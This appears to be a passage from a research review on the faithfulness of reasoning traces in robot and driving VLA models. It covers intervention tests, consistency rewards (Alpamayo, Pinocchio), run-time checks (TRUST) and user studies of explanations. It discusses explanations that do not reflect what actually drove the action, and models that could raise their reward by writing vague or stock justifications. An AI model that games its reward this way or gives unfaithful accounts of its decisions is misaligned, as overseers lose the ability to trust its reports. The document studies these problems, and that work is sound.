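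Chembu and colleagues conclude that the rationale is "functionally decorative". One scene is weak evidence for this, especially since the light is green and the car is already accelerating. Those cues can't fully explain why the text had no effect, because Alpamayo 1.5 still did not respond to it when the researchers hid both the images and the car's past motion. The two teams' results may differ because they inserted the text differently. Manalu and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it covers 349 driving events and *VLADriveBench* also found that this model's text influences its path.

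### Stopping the reasoning early

An experimenter can also interrupt a trace without writing a replacement. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fast ECoT*, which presents a method meant to speed up Embodied Chain-of-Thought by reusing parts of the previous trace and writing the fields in parallel. To check whether this weakened the connection between text and action, they forced the policy to act after each reasoning step and compared that action with the one it chose after the full trace.

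With A for the final action and A_i for the action after i steps, the score is

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions' numbers. Suppose the robot in the corridor writes a three-step trace and ends with a speed of 0. Forced to act after zero, one, two and three steps, it outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0 metres per second. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the action changed when the robot wrote the second step.

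Duan and colleagues call this score action faithfulness and interpret larger distances as greater faithfulness. The score can indicate when the policy's action becomes fixed, and a score near zero at the start is good evidence that the rest of the trace made little difference. A large distance is harder to interpret. The speed may have changed because of the second step's meaning, or because cutting the trace short makes the policy behave oddly. A policy that moved erratically after every interruption would therefore score very high.

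Over 1,000 steps in LIBERO, the distances were notably small when the policy had written no reasoning. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because their model started out as OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. If so, the policy could still derive much of its final action directly from the image, without the reasoning trace.

The fastest version of Fast ECoT updates its reasoning in the background, so the arm acts on slightly older reasoning. This version generally scored lower than the original method on how much its actions depended on its reasoning, but it succeeded in 77.5% of simulated trials, compared with 70.3% for the original.

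### Better performance without the text

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested whether robot arms benefit from training on reasoning traces or from generating text later. They considered three explanations for the benefit. Learning to write about objects and movements might improve the network's internal features. The traces might make the link between images and actions easier to learn by breaking it into smaller steps. Or the extra tokens might give the network more computation.

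They trained a policy for each explanation and for some combinations, and used the name ECoT-Lite for the versions that act without writing anything. The simulated results are averages over 13,500 episodes per policy, some with moved objects or added clutter. Each policy also had about 110 trials on a real arm.

| Training | Text at run time | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
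| Actions only | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Trace before every action | Full trace | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Trace before the action, randomly left out of some examples | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Traces first, then actions in a later stage | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Filler tokens in place of a trace | Filler | 63% to 64% | Not tested |

In simulation, training with traces raised success by 9.2 points, and 9.0 of those points remained when the policy had learned to work without traces and produced no text at run time. Filler tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation is an unlikely explanation for the gain, at least for this fairly small model. A policy that received traces as input during training but did not learn to write them reached only 70.3% success. Learning to produce the text therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

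On the real arm, writing the trace at run time still improved performance. The full method gained 27 points over the policy trained only on actions, while the two versions without run-time text gained about 10 and 19. When it wrote no text, the policy trained on partly missing traces tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues think the simulated tasks were repetitive enough for the policy to memorise the reasoning, whereas the real ones were more varied.

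The benefit also varied by task. When the arm had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded in 66.7% of trials with a trace and at most 22.2% without. But when it had to put a watermelon on a towel, both versions that wrote no trace succeeded in 83.3% of trials, compared with 66.7% for the version that wrote one.

Better performance is poor evidence that a robot's text influences its actions. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful. A reasoning trace can also be useful without being accurate. Chen and colleagues show several traces that contain wrong or invented details, yet the robot still completed its task in those runs.

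In a more extreme case from driving, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 examples and withheld different kinds of information from each model. Leaving out the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, but leaving out the car's speed, past positions and route lowered them substantially. A model trained on those details alone, without images or reasoning, planned as well as one that had everything, and sometimes better.

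Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a step in planning. The experiments make this plausible but, as Manalu and colleagues point out, don't test it directly, because a model trained without reasoning is a different model.

### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Many researchers still present reasoning traces as a way to understand a model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought did so. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. The sample is small, but robotics and driving researchers seem more inclined than most to make this claim.

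Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain the model unless someone has verified it. They imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trusted the text would look for a fault in detection rather than in classification. Most of their evidence comes from language models, which often reach an answer by several routes at once and write down only one. This also complicates deletion tests, because a model that used a sentence may still reach the same answer by another route after the sentence is deleted.

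Developers of reasoning VLAs answer that people can read the text and correct it. Correction only requires the text to influence the action, and there is good evidence that it does in some policies. Trinh and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect than Zawalski and colleagues' correction test, because the correct trace had to counteract a wrong instruction. Neither result applies to every model, and rewriting AutoVLA's or ORION's decision would probably not correct the model's action.

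The claim that a person can learn from the text why the robot acted is harder to support. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought causal if changing it changes the output, and faithful only if it also includes everything relevant to the decision. DeepThinkVLA's object names are causal in this sense, but that doesn't show that the trace is complete. The robot still succeeded in 76.5% of episodes with the wrong names, which suggests that the instruction and image often determine the action. ECoT-Lite and Song and colleagues' experiments considerably weaken a different claim, that robots perform well because they reason in words.

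Barez and colleagues acknowledge another defence, that a plausible explanation can help a person check a decision even if the model reached it differently. An engineer can compare "the left lane is clear" with the video whether or not the sentence influenced the car. This can confirm that the lane was clear, but it doesn't show whether the car would still have moved left if the lane had been blocked.

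The edits to DeepThinkVLA and the driving models mostly changed what the robot was supposed to do, so they don't show whether the stated reason itself influences the action. One test would be to give a driving model a self-contradictory trace, such as "nudge left because a van is blocking the left side", and see whether the car follows the stated action or the reason.

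## Training and run-time methods that make rationales more reliable

Ordinary training does not penalise a model when its rationale describes a stop but its planned path continues. Developers have tried to fix this during training, by rewarding text that fits the scene and the motion, and at run time, by checking the text or the motion before the robot moves. These methods often make the text more accurate, but it is harder to establish whether the text also better explains why the robot acted.

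### Alpamayo's three rewards

After teaching Alpamayo-R1 to imitate recorded driving, NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces several traces and paths for the same scene. Each attempt i earns a reward r_i, and software subtracts the group's average reward r̄:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Training then favours the attempts with the highest A. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward with three parts:

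1. A large reasoning model grades the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the dataset's reference trace. It also receives the camera images.
2. Software translates the path into meta-actions and compares them with the behaviour stated in the trace. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. A trace that states no recognisable decision also earns 0.
3. A score for the path penalises distance from the expert's path, collisions and sudden changes in acceleration.

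NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Path error (ADE) | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

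Rewarding only the reasoning grade improved it greatly, but the text and the path agreed less often. A developer who judged the model by its explanations alone would have missed this decline. The consistency reward reversed it. In the earlier stop-sign example, where the path stopped halfway and never resumed, the model now stops and then pulls away, matching its reasoning trace.

Some of the improvement comes from how it was tested, because NVIDIA measured reasoning with the same kind of grader that supplied the reward. The model can also increase its reward by stating its decision in stock phrases that the software recognises. And it gets the same reward for matching its sentence to its path whether it learns to drive as it wrote or works out the path from the image and learns to describe that.

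Some evidence suggests that Alpamayo learned to follow its written decisions when driving. According to *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share an architecture, and 1.5 adds reinforcement learning to align text and action. When Manalu and colleagues replaced the models' written decisions with ones from other scenes, 1.5's path changed much more than R1's. Other differences between the versions could also explain this. Annotators still found mismatches between text and action in Alpamayo 1.5, so the training did not remove them all.

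The consistency reward may also make models worse at answering causal questions. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points lower on causal questions about driving than the VLM it was built from. They suggest that the reward is a probable cause, because it ties the model's language to its own manoeuvres and doesn't reward correct answers to open questions. This hypothesis rests on only three driving models with different rewards, and the drop could also come from further training itself, which often weakens skills it doesn't cover.

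*WorkDrive* (2026), which covers driving through roadworks, uses a simpler rule. It multiplies a reward for correct formatting by a reward for agreement between the stated meta-action and the path's average curvature. Such a rule can give wrong results for a path on a bend, as can the automatic checks of direction described earlier.

### Better paths without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning improves the text and the path together. They ran the versions of Alpamayo from before and after this training on the same 200 recorded scenes. An annotator read both traces, noted whether they differed in substance, and judged whether each fitted the camera image. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the expert's, sideways and along the road.

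The path often improved even when the text did not. The later version reduced sideways error most reliably where its text had improved, but it also tended to do better where both versions had written much the same wrong text, and even where the earlier text was better. The earlier version did better only where one wrong account had replaced another.

Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. The 200 scenes are split into six categories, so some categories must be small. A reward for accurate paths can also improve driving directly, whether or not the text improves. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can't infer better reasoning from better driving.

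### Pinocchio's five links

Foutter and colleagues built a critic, Pinocchio, to reward a driving model's reasoning at each stage. Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, states one meta-action for speed and another for steering, and outputs a six-second path. Pinocchio checks five links between these stages.

| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Camera image to description | The description mentions a cyclist who isn't there |
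| Description to justification | The justification cites a red light that the description leaves out |
| Justification to meta-action | The justification is to let the pedestrian cross, but the meta-action is to maintain speed |
| Meta-action to path | The meta-action is "yield", but the path keeps its speed |
| Justification to path | The justification says the car will stop, but the path only slows a little |

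The fifth link catches failures that the other four allow. For example, a path on which the robot slows slightly may satisfy "yield" but contradict a justification that describes a full stop.

Pinocchio is a VLM with 4 billion parameters. Its training data came from 40,000 records in four equal groups: annotations by Google's Gemini, outputs from the driving model, records with one part swapped for another record's, and records in which Gemini deliberately inserted an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every link as consistent or inconsistent. On 250 records kept out of training, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 0.87 overall. It was lowest for the first two links, at 0.81 and 0.78.

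The labels used to train Pinocchio on the second link also don't quite match what that link is supposed to check. Gemini's instructions were to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description, so a justification could contradict the description and still be labeled consistent.

During reinforcement learning, the driving model's reward is

r = −ADE + Σ log P(link is consistent) + format reward

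where the sum covers the five links and P is Pinocchio's estimate. The format reward is 1 for a well-formed output and −10 for any other. The logarithm makes one bad link expensive. If all five links have a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If four have 0.99 and one has 0.05, the sum is −3.04. The bad link costs as much as 2.5 metres of extra path error, so the model can't easily make up for it with good scores elsewhere.

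### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues justify this reward with a proof about their strictest kind of faithfulness, in which the scene affects the action only through the trace. A trace passes if all five links are consistent.

In a strictly faithful policy, each stage depends only on the one before it. The description comes from the image, the justification from the description, the meta-action from the justification and the path from the meta-action. Anything in a later stage must therefore have come through the earlier ones, and a perfect judge would find every link consistent. This includes the link from justification to path, which skips a stage, because the justification affects the path only through the meta-action.

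The converse fails because, as noted earlier, a policy can pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

The first half of the proof also assumes that each stage uses the previous one in its ordinary sense. The robot that writes "a person is ahead" in every corridor stops because of that sentence. Its text fully determines its action, but the first link fails when the corridor is empty. A policy that always turned left after writing "turn right" would fail the fourth link for the same reason. An explanation must be consistent to be both influential and true, but text can influence an action without being true.

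### Results on German and US roads

Foutter and colleagues trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the US and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with other rewards, including path error alone and scores from a general-purpose VLM that graded each trace against a reference on Alpamayo's 0-to-5 scale. They used Gemini to judge the results.

| Reward | Path error (ADE) | All five links consistent | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
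|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| VLM judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces overall, but its path error was about 4% higher than with training on path error alone. Most of its advantage over the VLM judge came from stronger links between the trace and the path. The VLM judge did better at matching the description to the image, perhaps because it had a reference description. On about 15,000 US scenes, Pinocchio's lead was smaller, 64.8% to 62.4%.

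Another reward came closer to training on the overwriting test. In the notation used earlier, with z′ now a trace that implies a different manoeuvre, it was

tanh(10 × [p(a | z, o) − average p(a | z′, o)])

where p is the average probability that the model assigns to each point on the path. The model earns more if its path becomes less likely after the wrong text. Only 43.9% of the resulting traces were fully consistent, about the same as with path error alone. But Foutter and colleagues didn't test whether the path followed overwritten text, so this reward may have increased the text's influence without improving its accuracy.

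A model could also raise its score by writing vaguer justifications, because Gemini is instructed to count a justification as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about the motion. "Proceed with care" would pass where "brake to a stop" might fail. The paper does not report whether the trained model's justifications became vaguer.

### The hazard test

For a harder test, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini edit 66 of the German scenes to add a hazard, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. A model passed the text part of the test if it identified the hazard and stated a suitable response. It passed the path part if the path changed sensibly from the one it had planned for the unedited scene. The overall score required the text, the path and the hazard to fit together. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

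| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Trained with the VLM judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Trained on path error | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

(Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes better than 66, perhaps because the judge could not score one.)

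According to the paper's abstract, Pinocchio made the model 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo. That ratio compares 7.6% with 4.6%, or five scenes with three, and the difference could easily be chance. The gap in path responses, 21 scenes against 10, is better evidence. However, the editor changed only the forward camera image, which may have put Alpamayo at a disadvantage because it normally uses several cameras. All four models failed the overall test in more than 90% of scenes.

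In one edited scene, a cyclist appears in the road. The model trained on path error wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. The model trained with Pinocchio mentioned the cyclist and braked.

Models from one family, Gemini, wrote the reasoning that the driving model first learned to imitate, labelled Pinocchio's training data, added the hazards and judged the results. If they share a systematic error, such as accepting justifications that people would reject, Pinocchio will learn it and the final score will reward it. Foutter and colleagues checked 100 traces with four annotators and found that Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The annotators often disagreed with each other about whether a description fitted the image. People also helped to refine the hazard judge's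 instructions on a separate set of scenes, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with them.

### Keeping the reasoning that predicts the action

Pinocchio needs a second model to decide whether a trace is good. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, avoid this by keeping the reasoning that best predicts the expert's action. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, works as follows:

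1. A general-purpose model receives a recorded scene and the expert's action, and writes several kinds of reasoning, such as a plan, a list of objects and a reason for the next movement.
2. Software builds many different traces by randomly leaving some of these parts out.
3. A single VLA learns two tasks from them: to write a trace and then act, and to write a trace when it already has the action.
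4. For each recorded action, the VLA writes several candidate traces in hindsight. Software gives each one a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
5. A new VLA learns from the chosen traces.

The weight of a trace z is

w(z) = policy(z, a | o) / q(z | a, o)

where the top is the probability of writing the trace and then taking the expert's action, and the bottom is the probability of writing the trace in hindsight. Suppose the expert moved the arm right. The VLA writes "the pepper is to the right" with probability 0.2 beforehand and 0.3 in hindsight, and after writing it takes the expert's action with probability 0.6. The weight is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 0.4. It writes "the lighting is warm" with probability 0.3 either way, and then takes the expert's action with probability 0.2, so the weight is 0.2. Software is twice as likely to keep the sentence about the pepper.

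If all these probabilities were exact, Bayes' rule would give both sentences the same weight, policy(a | o). The weights differ because a real network predicts some actions better after certain text. The weights therefore measure how much each sentence helps this network imitate the expert, and a helpful sentence can still be false of the scene.

The method shortened the policies' output and usually improved their performance. In 90 simulated tasks, it cut average output from 257 to 129 tokens and raised success from 78.6% to 79.5%. On a real robot arm, the policy succeeded in 80% of 117 trials, compared with 63% for one trained on every kind of reasoning. Neither policy wrote any text during those trials, so the difference reflects better training and is not evidence about explanations. In driving, average path error fell from 0.73 to 0.68 metres and the collision rate fell from 0.38% to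 0.30%.

Selecting traces for usefulness sometimes also makes them more truthful. In an article for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers report that traces from the driving version contained less invented "past experience". Object lists also became more relevant. The selected lists contained only objects that mattered to the task 25% of the time, whereas lists of every visible object almost never did. However, the filter is not very strict. When Ganai and colleagues added subjective remarks about the weather to a navigation task, about 37% of the selected traces still contained them, compared with the 50% expected with random inclusion.

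In other cases the method rewards reasoning that is useful for prediction even if it is false. The Stanford AI Lab article defines good reasoning as whatever best explains why the expert's action was correct, and the method never checks a trace against the image. If the labelling model tends to write "the cup is behind the plate" whenever the arm moves forward, that sentence predicts forward motion and gets a high weight even when the cup is somewhere else. The method also tends to discard the reasons for an action, which a person would want. For robot arms, it kept short statements such as "move right" more often than the reasons for them, because the reasons added little to the prediction, so the resulting robot may be more capable but explain less.

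### Choosing an action that fits the plan

Training improves a model on average, but a particular reasoning trace can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues point out that rewards of this kind do not check at run time whether the reasoning is reliable. The simplest remedy is to keep the text unchanged and search for an action that matches it.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a run-time method for making a robot arm's motions match its written plan. The arm's policy writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" before each part of a task. The policy is partly random, so the same plan can lead to different motions, and in some of them the arm picks up the cream cheese instead. The method samples ten action sequences and simulates each one up to the point where the policy would next write a plan. GPT-4o then compares the final images with the current plan, and the robot executes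 the first sequence whose images match it.

These are the success rates in simulation for policies trained on the largest of three datasets.

| Test | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |

The gains depend on the policy producing at least one suitable sequence. With the smallest dataset, checking did not help with new combinations of skills (16%, compared with 18% without it). GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially when judging whether the gripper was touching an object or when something blocked the view.

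Sampling and checking ten sequences raised the average time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Some waits are longer than this average, since each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds in the background. A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues ran the candidates in copies of the simulator they used for the test, so the predictions were essentially perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could make a bad action look good.

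The method also lets the plan help determine the system's action, even if the plan has no influence inside the policy. If someone overwrote "pick up the soup" with "pick up the butter", GPT-4o would reject the action sequences that picked up the soup and accept one that picked up the butter, provided that the policy had sampled one.

Checking the motion against the plan makes the robot more likely to carry out a correct plan, but also a wrong one. Suppose a person asks for the soup and the policy plans to pick up the butter. Without checking, the arm might pick up the soup anyway, because the instruction and the image still influence the motion. With checking, GPT-4o would reject that motion and select one that picks up the butter. The motion would match the text, but the robot would do the wrong task more reliably. Wu and colleagues rarely faced this problem on familiar tasks. With the smallest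 dataset, all the plans for those tasks were correct, and most failures came from the motion. In unfamiliar scenes, the plan itself also needs checking.

### Steering the text as the model writes it

*When Reasoning Helps Action*, published in October 2026, presents TRUST, a system that estimates from a partly written reasoning trace whether the finished trace will be correct. If that seems unlikely, TRUST steers the wording. It does not change the robot's policy.

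To train TRUST, the researchers sampled six traces for each scene and kept the scenes where the traces contradicted each other. A VLM then labelled a trace correct only if its claims fitted the image and its proposed behaviour suited the scene. This test can therefore reject a wrong plan, unlike the one in *Do What You Say*. TRUST learned to predict the final label from every point in the trace.

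When its estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST considers the ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

new probability ∝ policy(token) × exp(β × (g − ḡ))

Here g is the log-odds that the trace will be correct if the policy writes that token, ḡ is the average over the ten, and β sets the strength. For example, a driving model might be about to write "accelerate" with probability 0.9 or "stop" with probability 0.1. The log-odds for "stop" are 0.1 above the average and those for "accelerate" are 0.1 below. With β = 15, the setting used for driving, the probability of "stop" rises to 0.69.

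On 730 traces from Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST's warnings agreed with the judge, Claude Opus 5, 88.9% of the time. Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%, fixing about 134 wrong traces and spoiling about 31 correct ones. Writing four complete traces and choosing the best took about as long as steering. It fixed fewer wrong traces (81) but also spoiled fewer correct ones (8). A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded a sample of 100 scenes more strictly, but the improvement was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

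The corrections also changed the driving. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. When the researchers substituted a trace that named the arrow and called for a stop, the car slowed, and the path error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

The effect on safety is less certain. The researchers simulated 888 drives and selected 300 on which the unsteered model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. On those 300, collisions fell 30%, from 46 to 32. On all 888 they fell only from 144 to 136, because they rose from 98 to 104 on the other 588. Some of the unsteered model's bad results on the selected drives will also have been bad luck, so the selection favours any second attempt. Choosing the best of four traces, which provides a partial control for this, left collisions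 on the 300 drives at 46. Steering therefore probably helped on difficult drives, but a 30% reduction shouldn't be expected on ordinary ones.

Steering made the text of DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm policy, more accurate but did not improve its task performance. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Over 1,509 simulated episodes, the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%, as steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

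The gripper often did not do what the policy wrote. Only 9% of statements about grasping or releasing were followed by a matching finger movement, which rose to 14% with TRUST. About three-quarters were followed by no detectable movement. This measure is somewhat harsh, because the policy may write that it will grasp a bowl while the arm is still moving towards it. But when the policy wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

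The earlier experiments with swapped object names suggest another reason for the lack of improvement. DeepThinkVLA's actions depend on the object names in its text, and TRUST did not improve those names, which were already correct 94.4% of the time. TRUST mostly corrected statements that have little effect on the policy's actions.

TRUST is also slow, adding about 81% to Alpamayo's inference time for a total of about 2.3 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor. A car at 15 metres per second would travel 34 metres in that time. The traces that TRUST makes wrong are a problem too, because a policy that follows corrected text will probably follow them as well.

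### Relying less on doubtful text

A system can reduce a trace's influence instead of correcting it. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) notes that Alpamayo 1.5's traces still contain errors after training for consistency. Its method learns from measured results how strongly the trace should guide the vehicle's path. The method outperformed fixed weights in simulation and achieved the best published result on the hidden test set of Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark.

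Varying how much the planned path relies on the reasoning trace can protect the car from a wrong trace, but it makes the trace harder to interpret. A passenger would read the same "nudge left because of the parked van" whether the path relied on it heavily or hardly at all. To use the trace as an explanation, they would also need to know how much weight the system gave it.

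## What people do with correct and incorrect explanations

Passengers and co-workers read or hear a robot's explanation and compare it with what they can see, since they usually can't overwrite the robot's text or erase objects from its camera image. They then decide what to expect from the robot and whether to rely on it. User studies measure how well people do this. These studies cover fewer cases than the automatic tests, and many use simulations or recorded videos, but those tests can't show whether an explanation helps a person.

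### Predicting a search-and-rescue agent

Zhang and colleagues tested their decision-tree explanations on 29 people, who watched animations of the medic and the engineer without knowing either agent's strategy. In one task, participants guessed an agent's next move, read an explanation, marked any errors in it and guessed again. In the other, they compared two explanations, marked errors in both and rated which was more helpful.

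A language model wrote one set of explanations from the tree path and another from recorded states and actions. A template turned the tree path directly into text for a third set, and a human expert wrote a fourth. The table compares the language model's tree-based explanations with each of the other three sets.

| Alternative | Odds of a correct prediction with the tree-based explanation, relative to the alternative | Which one participants preferred |
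|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14 times as high | Not tested |
| Language model, from states and actions | 18 times as high | No significant preference |
| Template | 4 times as high | Tree-based |
| Human expert | No significant difference | Expert's |

(The paper's main text and appendix match the three ratios to different alternatives. The table follows the appendix, which fits the reported standard errors better. The tree-based explanations come out ahead of all three either way.)

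Most readers will overestimate the difference when it is given as odds. If people guessed correctly 30% of the time without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 14 would raise that to 86%, which is still a large improvement. The comparison with the expert is less informative. It depends on 16 cases in which only one of the two explanations led to a correct prediction, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The reported p-value is consistent with a split of 10 to 6 in those cases.

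Participants found explanations based on states and actions about as helpful as tree-based ones, although their predictions were far worse with the former. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that a state-and-action explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been right for an agent with a different strategy.

Participants' error marks were not significantly associated with the real hallucinations (odds ratio 1.6, where 1 means no relation). This estimate is too imprecise to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have been very bad at spotting errors or fairly good at it. Real hallucinations also had no significant effect on predictions, perhaps because some of them didn't matter. For example,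 an explanation can invent a victim in a distant room and still lead the reader to the right next move.

The participants were mostly university students, and they rated helpfulness with a single question. The agents moved around a grid of 20 rooms under hand-written rules, which is much simpler than controlling a robot arm in a kitchen. The software produced explanations only when the tree that copied the agent chose the same action as the agent, so the study doesn't cover cases where the tree got the action wrong.

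### A car that gives the wrong reason

People notice errors that contradict what they can see. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each participant saw three versions of nine scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car drove lawfully and well in every scene, and only the explanation changed between versions. The car displayed the explanation on its dashboard and read it aloud in a synthetic voice.

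When a car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second explanation gave the right action but named a cyclist as the reason. The third, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road," gave the wrong action and the wrong reason. After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rather rely on it or take control.

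| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half between the first and last columns, although the driving was the same. Confidence and satisfaction were each roughly another half point lower when the car wrongly described its action as one that would have caused a crash.

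Losing confidence in a car's driving after an incorrect explanation is reasonable if the same faulty perception could affect both the explanation and the steering. It is less reasonable if the car's path doesn't depend on its text, but a passenger has no way to tell which kind of car they are in.

Errors were probably easier to spot in this study than on a real journey, because participants saw the same scene with three different explanations and two-thirds of all the explanations were wrong. The ratings also record only what people said they would do while watching a video, not whether they would have taken control of the car. Kaufman and colleagues did not test a car that gave no explanation, so the results can't show whether an accurate explanation is better than none. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars did not change after the 27 videos, though they felt they understood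 the cars' decisions less well.

All the errors concerned the scene or the motion, which a passenger can check by looking out of the window. If a car had braked because of a shadow while a pedestrian happened to be crossing, and its explanation cited the pedestrian, this study would have counted the explanation as accurate. The passengers would have been satisfied with it and more confident in the car.

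### Real robots

Checking an explanation is hardest for people who can't see what it describes. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot guided 12 people along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model announced what was ahead in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

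The best-rated version announced both obstacles and the planned route every three seconds. It scored 3.74 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.30 for a version that announced only obstacles and 3.26 for one that gave more frequent updates. But both versions that announced the route sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. One participant noticed that the words didn't match the motion and was less satisfied as a result. The paper doesn't report how many false announcements there were or how many went unnoticed. The robot's object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants bumped into them.

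Both participants who were blind or visually impaired said that the robot's definite wording made them trust it more, and one said it "wasn't guessing". But the wording did not show how certain the robot was. The eight-word limit left little room to express doubt, and a false turn would have sounded as definite as a real one.

Trust in the robot and satisfaction with its explanations had a correlation of 0.949. This doesn't establish that better explanations are critical for trust, though Young and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. The correlation may be high partly because participants answered both sets of questions on the same form, some of the trust questions were about communication, and people who rate one thing highly tend to rate others highly too.

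*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), another study with a real robot, tested which explanations people preferred and whether explanations helped them predict what the robot would do next. The robot was talking with two people and had to decide whom to address and whether to ask, answer or comment. Twenty participants watched recorded clips and read explanations from two versions of the decision model, one that made the decision in stages and one that made it all at once. In 80 side-by-side comparisons, participants chose the staged explanation 45 times and the other 23 times. But neither kind improved their predictions compared with no explanation at all. Each person saw only a handful of clips, so the study could have missed a small benefit, and Nigro and colleagues point out that several responses are often plausible in a conversation.

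### Whether counterfactuals help

The evidence that counterfactuals help people predict a model goes back to systems that answer questions about photographs. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, used software to remove objects from a photograph and showed users how the model's answer changed. Users then predicted whether removing yet another object would change the answer. Those who had seen two edited images scored 67.0%, compared with 61.3% for those who had seen none. (All the averages here give equal weight to both possible outcomes, so guessing would score 50%.)

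A harder task was to predict whether the model would answer the same question correctly for a new photograph.

| What users saw first | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further examples | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Two random examples | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Two edited images, with regions chosen from human attention data | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
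| Two edited images, with regions chosen from the model's attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Two real photographs with different correct answers | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

Alipour and colleagues emphasise the average scores, which were highest for real photographs. For a robot, users' ability to anticipate failures (the third column) matters more, because people need to know when to step in. Only the edits guided by human attention noticeably improved this ability. The real photographs mostly made users expect the model to be right. Automatically chosen edits, which a robot would have to use, did worse on average than random examples.

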